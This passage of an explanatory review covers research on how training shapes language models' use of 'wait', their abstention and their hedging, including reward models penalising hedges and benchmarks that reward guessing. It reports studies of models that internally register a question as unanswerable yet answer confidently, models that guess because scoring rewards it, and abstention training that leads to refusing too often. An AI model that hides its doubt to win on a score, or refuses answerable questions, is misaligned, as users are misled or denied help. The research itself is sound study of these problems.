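| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, the same kind of training | under 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2% → 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on reasoning traces | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
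| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, reinforcement learning from a base that uses "wait" | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy, but only the one trained on reasoning traces regularly writes "wait". (Their starting scores differ because the researchers used different prompts.)

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the 18 cases. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining had included extra reasoning text and synthetic data. Nobody outside the company knows whether that data contained reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning may have either selected an existing habit or created a new one.

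Olmo 3 began using the word "wait" during mid-training, when the Allen Institute added reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the resulting base model then made the word more common, though how much depended heavily on the decoding settings. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own version of reinforcement learning, without a penalty for drifting from the base model, the word didn't become more common.

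Reinforcement learning can also remove a habit that a model learned from a small fine-tuning set. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 reasoning traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote the word zero times in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also almost disappeared when the researchers raised the limit on reply length. This makes it less likely that the training simply favoured shorter replies, which was possible because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies had reached the original limit and earned no reward. When the model was fine-tuned on only 64 traces, it used the word less often and again lost it during reinforcement learning.

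Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" signals an error. They gave Olmo 3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake added. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the solutions with a mistake and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better sign of a mistake, although the model also wrote it more often when there was none.

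Counting a word avoids some of the problems of asking a language model to judge behaviour. Human experts labelled 60 sentences from Olmo 3 according to whether they revised an earlier step. After weighting the sample, Kou and colleagues found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One model judge's labels instead showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had counted too many revisions at the start. A second judge's labels were close to the experts', showing a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%.

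Most of this history is observational. The models that write "wait" also differ from those that don't in their data and training methods. Kou and colleagues can identify the stage of training when the word appeared, but not the particular examples it came from.

### Answer order and admitted doubt

The studies with known or traceable training data tracked only mathematical formats and one word, so applying their results to answer order or admissions of uncertainty is an inference. All three of Zhao's formats put the working before the final answer, so the experiments did not test whether reinforcement learning favors answer-first or reasoning-first replies.

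Later training still seems most likely to set answer order by selecting one that the model learned in pretraining. Quiz pages, forums and textbooks contain both conclusion-first and reasoning-first answers, so a base model can probably produce either, and a few examples or a modest reward would be enough to favour one. The favoured order should then depend on the questions and on what earns the reward. For example, a reward for correct mathematics should favour visible replies that reason first mainly in models without a hidden channel for reasoning.

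It is harder to infer from these results which training stage leads a model to admit doubt. A model that writes "wait" in its reasoning is questioning a step, and it may still give a confident answer. Reward models trained on human ratings may also treat a hedge in the final reply quite differently from how a mathematics checker treats "wait". Even if pretraining supplies many ways to express doubt, the later stages could keep some and remove others.

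## Answering or saying "I don't know"

If a user asks where an obscure composer was born, a model that never learned the answer can guess a city or reply "I don't know". It can also give a partial answer, such as the country, or ask a clarifying question, such as which of two composers with that name the user means.

Researchers define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including partial answers and caveats. In one of its examples, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight is more useful here than saying "I don't know". *PhantomBench* sorts abstentions into five kinds, including expressing uncertainty, offering an alternative and asking for context.

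The experiments also use two kinds of question. An unfamiliar question has an answer, but the model didn't learn it in pretraining. An unanswerable question has no answer anyone could give, because it rests on a false premise, leaves out a necessary detail or asks about the future. A model could handle one kind well and the other badly.

### Not knowing and not saying so

A model that guesses wrong may have no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it may have one and guess anyway.

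Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the second cause in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every token a raw score. The researchers compared the best token for starting an answer with the best token for starting an abstention:

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

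A positive margin favours answering. In one example the margin is 3.25, which makes the top answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

In about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable question had the lower margin. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

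Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of control rather than a lack of knowledge. The margin alone doesn't prove that, because a signal that ranks pairs correctly 81% of the time will still be misleading on many single questions. Their better evidence comes from a small classifier that read the activity of the model parts most responsible for the choice. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, so the models contained relevant information that they didn't use in their replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap in reasoning models, which show internal signs that a problem has no solution but don't tell the user.

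Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. The circuit is active for any question unless something suppresses it. Anthropic calls this a default, meaning the circuit's starting state, not how often the model abstains. Features for known entities suppress the circuit when a question names the basketball player Michael Jordan, so Claude answers, but the circuit stays active for the unknown "Michael Batkin", and Claude declines.

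The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features artificially, and Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic found that the same fault can happen naturally when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, in which case the internal signal itself is wrong. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also reports internal signals for whether a model recognises an entity. According to the paper's workshop version, altering these signals can make a model refuse questions about entities it knows or invent facts about ones it doesn't.

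The open models seem to work in almost the opposite way to Claude. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts of these models that favour an answer act in earlier layers, while the parts that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. The difference could come from the training, the questions (names in one case, mostly unanswerable questions in the other) or the methods. None of these studies traces the mechanisms back to training examples, which requires fine-tuning experiments.

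### Falling back on the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

Their reasoning starts from what a model can learn from each example. If the question is familiar, pretraining has already linked it to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. If it isn't, the model has nothing to build on, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what replies to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess":

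P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the reply, or the reward, attached to example i. In supervised fine-tuning, the minimum gives each reply a probability equal to its frequency. If 70% of the unfamiliar examples have the reply "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know" with 70% probability.

Kang and colleagues first tested this on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. In one copy's training data, the right letters were spread evenly over A to D. In another's, the right letter for unfamiliar examples was always B or C, split evenly between them. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right letter was.

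They then used trivia questions. The pretrained model answered each question 12 times, and the question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. Three copies trained on different labels:

- **True answers:** every example had its correct answer.
- **Targeted "I don't know":** familiar examples had the correct answer and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- **Random "I don't know":** the same share of examples had "I don't know", but regardless of familiarity.

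The first two copies answered most familiar questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The second and third copies had seen the phrase equally often, so the difference between them must come from which questions were labeled "I don't know".

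For example, a hypothetical test has 1,000 questions, 600 familiar and 400 unfamiliar, and the training data has the same proportions. When the model answers, it is right on 90% of the familiar questions and 10% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Training labels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 580 | 420 | 0 | 58% |
| Targeted "I don't know" | 540 | 60 | 400 | 90% |
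| Random "I don't know" | 348 | 252 | 400 | 58% |

The random labels lower the guessing rate from 100% to 252/652, or 39%, although that model is no better at telling what it knows.

The table assumes random sampling, and greedy decoding could hide the problem. On a familiar question, the third model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, more than the 40% for "I don't know". On an unfamiliar one, the 60% left for answers is spread over many guesses, so "I don't know" is likely to be the most probable reply. With greedy decoding, the model would then seem to abstain sensibly. Kang and colleagues sampled the models' replies, which kept the difference visible.

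### Rewards for guessing or abstaining

In reinforcement learning there are no labels, and the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

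Answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero in the first version, but only when p is above 0.6 in the second. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is more than the −3 for abstaining in the first version but less than the 0 in the second. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more and those trained with the second abstained more. Ordinary test scoring also favours guessing whenever p is above zero, because it gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.

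Before reinforcement learning on the trivia questions, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know" 40% of the time. If the model had never abstained, there would have been no abstentions to reinforce.

The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so these experiments don't show what happens on new topics. The theory describes what a model does with fully unfamiliar questions, but Kang and colleagues leave open what it does with partly familiar ones.

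An experiment on newer models supports the wider point that a few replies can shift a model's abstention rate. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-2B. They rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the training examples and left the questions unchanged. The models abstained on more unanswerable questions when the new replies were abstentions, and on fewer when the new replies gave answers.

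Luo and colleagues chose the examples by estimating how strongly each one affected abstention. One asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Rewriting these examples worked better than rewriting random ones, whereas deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. The researchers didn't select examples by familiarity, so this isn't a repeat of the trivia experiment. In some runs, a large early change shrank as training continued.

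### What new facts do to old ones

Training on true but unfamiliar answers can also make a model less accurate on facts it has already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers to each question from the pretrained model, using ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right.

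The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It did best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did.

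Accuracy fell most clearly on facts that the pretrained model had reliably got right. The table shows accuracy on those facts after training on a single kind of example.

| Fine-tuning examples | Best stopping point | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Facts the model never got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training alone can't explain the drop, because it barely hurt the model trained on partly known facts. Training on unknown facts raised accuracy on other unknown facts only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

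The damage also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results and found that memorising unknown facts equal to 10% of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points on the kinds of fact in training, and by about 0.3 points on seven kinds that were absent from it. Learning where a place is can therefore make a model slightly worse at naming who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

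### The cost of abstaining

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" seems to prevent much of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set that was half known and half unknown. With ordinary labels, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With "I don't know" labels, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 passes.

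Multiplying the accuracy by the share answered gives the outcome for every 100 questions.

| Labels on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

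So the number of right answers fell slightly, from 36.3 to 34.4, even though the 61.8% held steady. At the best stopping point, the new labels led to 6.7 fewer right answers and 34.6 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true for most factual questions but perhaps not for quizzes. These figures come from one model and one set of short questions, and the balance could differ for another model.

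### Leaving facts out of longer replies

In a biography or a plot summary, a model may be able to give some facts correctly but not others, so answering "I don't know" would leave out too much. Kang and colleagues wanted models to leave out only the doubtful details. Asked for the premise of "Sam and Friends", a copy of Llama 2 7B with ordinary fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. A copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote only that "Sam and Friends" is a series of short films featuring puppets.

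The second copy's reward model needed special training, because reward models also score unfamiliar claims the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were scored. If those examples mostly have high scores, the reward model gives unfamiliar claims high scores too, and reinforcement learning then encourages the language model to make things up. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a cautious reward model on text generated by the same base model. Facts that are unfamiliar to the reward model are also unfamiliar to that base model, so the base model mostly gets them wrong, and those examples receive low scores.

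| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious version produced at least as many true facts as supervised fine-tuning did, so the gain didn't come from just writing less.

General instruction data involves a harder choice. Good human-written replies are full of specific facts that a model may not have learned. One reply in the LIMA set, for example, cites a specialist paper on the movement of certain brain cells. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long human-written answers. They then removed the quarter of the claims that the model was least sure of and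 trained again. The new model's replies were more truthful but less helpful.

Adding LIMA to the full set of long answers had the opposite effect. The helpfulness score rose from 15.6 to 26.3, while the share of true claims in biographies fell from 50.2% to 46.8%. Part of this trade-off arises because Wu and colleagues told the model judge to ignore truthfulness when scoring helpfulness, so it could give a high score to a detailed reply even if the details were invented. A reader who checked the facts might find a smaller trade-off.

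### Do the abstentions fall on the right questions?

For short factual questions, the evidence mostly suggests that "I don't know" labels teach a model something about its own knowledge, and not just a phrase. In the trivia experiment, targeted labels taught the model to link the phrase to familiarity, while random labels taught only the phrase. PaLM's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 43% to 61.8%, whereas abstaining at random would have left it near 43%. Its choices were still far from perfect, since 38% of the answers it gave were wrong.

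*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a related method. The researchers had a pretrained model answer each training question once. They then built fine-tuning examples that all contained the true answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then its certainty, and the researchers count "unsure" as a refusal. The original pretrained model also did well on the questions that the fine-tuned model marked "sure", so the certainty reflects knowledge from pretraining.

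Results on new topics are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the topics in two question sets and tested on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Test on new topics | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (facts) | OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.42 | 69.41 |
| ParaRel (facts) | LLaMA-7B | 78.08 | 74.61 |
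| ParaRel (facts) | LLaMA-13B | 64.12 | 77.30 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.08 | 24.75 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | LLaMA-7B | 66.38 | 68.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | LLaMA-13B | 67.38 | 77.41 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six cases, but by a wide margin only for the largest model. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy, so some of the gain could come from more right answers rather than better judgement.

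The researchers describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. On questions with false premises, the 13-billion-parameter model refused 95.90% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 6.00% after ordinary fine-tuning. But that test included no questions the model should have answered.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it refuse too often. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained models to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. The models became better at rejecting questions the passage couldn't answer, but worse at answering the others. Further training on ordinary questions made them worse at rejecting. Li and colleagues reduced the problem with a second stage of training, in which the examples included extra instructions and the model learned to check that it had followed all of them. These results concern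 passages in the prompt, so they may not apply to facts from memory.

The objection is strongest for individual claims in long replies. Wu and colleagues also trained models to write a full answer and then list the claims they were unsure of. On most training sets, the lists agreed fairly well with a statistical measure of the model's uncertainty, with balanced accuracy between about 59% and 72%, where chance is 50%. They hardly agreed with the errors, at 50.5% to 54.7%. The models had learned to report the measure to some extent, but it was a poor guide to which claims were false. Even the best possible cut-off on it would have reached only about 62%.

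### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from early 2025 that reason before replying were, surprisingly, worse at noticing when a question has no answer. They collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chatbots they were built on. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average.

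The drop also occurred in mathematics, where these models are strongest. The researchers made problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained as often as before or less often.

Both reasoning models had learned from written-out reasoning traces, so their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but abstention on questions that lacked necessary context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training set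 had few such questions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered abstention overall. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers biases a model towards definite replies, as the first of the two trivia rewards did.

The reasoning traces contained more doubt than the final replies. A model could question whether a problem was solvable and then give a definite answer without mentioning that doubt. A model judge counted the abstentions and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

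Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce abstention if the reward gives credit for it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing or wrong. The model also refused more unanswerable questions in a set about rare facts that was absent from its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, while its accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed.

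## Hedging in training text, human ratings and test scores

A model that isn't sure of an answer can hedge, as in "I think it's Nouakchott", instead of stating the answer flatly or saying "I don't know". How often it hedges depends partly on how people hedge in the training text. Human raters then influence this through the replies they prefer, and developers through the tests they choose, which reward some replies over others.

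### Doubt in the training text

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of confidence in public collections of news articles, scientific papers, books and Reddit comments. The figure 100% was extremely common in news articles, often in quotations from people who were completely certain, while 50% was much more common in books and on Reddit than in papers. The use of words such as "probably" and "certainly" also varied with the kind of text. If a model's default is a mixture of its sources, its hedging should depend on which kind of text a question resembles.

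They also took 10,000 examples from each of four public supervised fine-tuning datasets. Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat contained more strengtheners, such as "certainly", than hedges, but Tülu 3 did not. In every set except Aya, most of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous, so this comparison leaves out much of the data.

To see whether models use the same expressions as the text, the researchers asked six commercial models questions from the MMLU exam. They then compared the ranking of expressions in the replies with the ranking in each collection, using Kendall's tau:

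τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the words, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53. If there were no ties, this means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was weaker for percentages, with τ as low as 0.06 in some comparisons.

This is weak evidence that the training text causes the habit. Ulmer and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the models were trained on these collections. Word frequencies in ordinary English could also explain much of the correlation, because "may" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any large body of text. A better test would be to train copies of one model on text with different amounts of hedging.

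Even a model that copied human hedging perfectly might not hedge in the right places. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and when the consequences are serious. When writers do hedge out of doubt, their hedges reflect what they know, but the rest of the model's training text may contain the answer many times or not at all.

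### More confidence without more knowledge

Fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared Pythia, a family of base models, with Dolly, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on instructions. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The paper measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option.

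| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-7B | 25.1% | 0.131 |
| Dolly-7B | 24.0% | 0.363 |
| Pythia-12B | 23.1% | 0.149 |
| Dolly-12B | 21.2% | 0.564 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so none of the models could do the task. The Pythia models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. If nearly all of Dolly-12B's calibration error was overconfidence, it gave its chosen answers an average probability of about 77%, the sum of its accuracy (0.21) and its calibration error (0.56).

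Each Dolly model started as the Pythia model of the same size, so the later training must account for the change. The comparison doesn't show which feature of Dolly's examples was responsible, and the gap might be smaller on a task the models could do. It also measures the probabilities a model assigns, which may not show in its wording, since a model can give one option a probability of 77% without writing "certainly" or "possibly".

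### Human ratings

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, questions from MMLU and measured how often their replies expressed confidence or doubt. With a plain exam prompt, the models almost never did (5% of replies according to the paper's text, 0% according to its table). Across prompts that asked for reasoning, a level of certainty or both, 20% of replies contained an expression of certainty and 14% a hedge. This wording was somewhat informative about accuracy, since replies with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time and those with a hedge 32%.

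The preference for strengtheners seems to appear late in training. Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts on earlier versions of the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning. The versions with preference training used more strengtheners than hedges.

They then looked for the cause in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" together with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average scores were:

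- **Plain statement:** 4.03
- **Strengthener:** 0.82
- **Hedge:** −1.86

Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the odds that a rater would prefer one reply to the other:

odds that A is preferred to B = exp(score of A − score of B)

Under this interpretation, a difference of 5.89 means the plain opening is about 360 times as likely to be preferred as the hedged one. Reinforcement learning with such a reward would strongly discourage hedging.

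The ratings behind the reward model were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train it and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. If 9% is the gap between the two shares, raters chose the plain text about 54.5% of the time, which is odds of only 1.2 to 1. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners.

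The reward model may have scored hedges so low because it exaggerated a small preference against hedging. Or the test may have exaggerated that preference, because it scored openings with no answer after them, which is an odd thing to score. Raters may also have rejected some hedged texts for their errors, since people and models hedge more when they are wrong. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so its choices may not reflect human preferences at all.

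A separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that plain statements do so well because they already sound confident without strengtheners. The researchers showed 25 people the opening of an AI's reply to a hard question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies with strengtheners. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

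That makes unhedged errors harmful. In a longer game of 50 questions, one group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20. In the later rounds, the wording matched the answers' accuracy, but this group still made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with an average of 97% for a group that never saw a misleading reply.

### Newer reward models

The bias against hedging was still there in March 2026. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study and the leader on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some right and wrong answers to exam, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

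A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one, which is close to the order in OpenAI's Model Spec. But hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The old OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4, but its accuracy was already near chance, so it had less room to fall.

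Fein and colleagues also proposed a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged replies and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. With p for that direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from every reply before scoring:

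h_new = h − (p · h) p

The table shows the effect on the RewardBench2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for MMLU questions.

| How often the reward model preferred | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| A hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| A plain right answer to a hedged right one, if it could pick the right answer | 99.7% | 65.4% |
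| A plain right answer to a hedged right one, if it couldn't | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, this model almost always preferred the plain version, whether or not it could identify the right answer. Afterwards, it still tended to prefer plain wording when it could identify the right answer, but tended to prefer a hedge when it couldn't. Across the five models, the average loss of accuracy from hedging shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative figure means hedging slightly improved accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

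The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to right and wrong answers and measured how well the label with the highest reward correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the top-ranked model on RewardBench2. A half-strength correction avoided that drop.

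Fein and colleagues showed that a developer can remove most of this bias from a reward model. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected rewards, so their results don't show how much more a chatbot would hedge, or whether it would hedge on the right questions.

### When the model states a percentage

A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, found that after preference training a model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy less well, but the percentages it wrote in its replies matched better.

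The confidence a model states and the probability it assigns to its answer are different outputs. When a model writes "70%", it is predicting text, and training can improve that prediction while the answer's probability becomes less well calibrated. This also limits what the Dolly result shows, since a model with badly calibrated probabilities might still state sensible percentages if asked.

The percentages that models state can still be poorly calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in commercial models, and the errors varied greatly with the role the prompt assigned. The improvement also helps only readers who ask for a percentage.

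### Why guessing pays on most tests

Raters may discourage hedging without meaning to, but test scores can discourage any admission of doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue for this in five steps:

1. Pretraining produces a base model that makes some false statements, even if its training text contains none.
2. Most influential tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
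3. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
4. Developers optimise their models for these tests.
5. Finished models therefore keep guessing, and a few extra tests that punish guessing won't outweigh all the others.

The argument for the first step compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

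error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the training text doesn't contain the birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the false ones, and the bound implies that it will often state a false one.

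The researchers use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many such gaps to expect for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would be of people the text hasn't covered. A well-calibrated base model should therefore be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

Errors are inevitable only for a model trained to match its training text this closely. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Later training could in principle move a model in that direction, so the remaining steps have to explain why it hasn't moved models further.

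Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a passable answer with invented facts.

The third step is simple arithmetic. Without a penalty, a guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

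p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

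Guessing can raise a model's position on a leaderboard that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 400, and the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. Without a penalty, the second model scores 640 and the first scores 600. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second model's score falls to 280, while the first still scores 600.

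### How well the argument holds up

The fourth step has the least direct support. Kalai and colleagues surveyed tests, and a test affects a model only if developers train towards it or use its score to choose between versions. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the AA-Omniscience test, agrees that scoring without a penalty encourages models and the labs that train them to attempt every question. Experiments also support the mechanism. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments, changing the reward for abstaining changed how often models guessed, and in Tülu 3, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered abstention overall.

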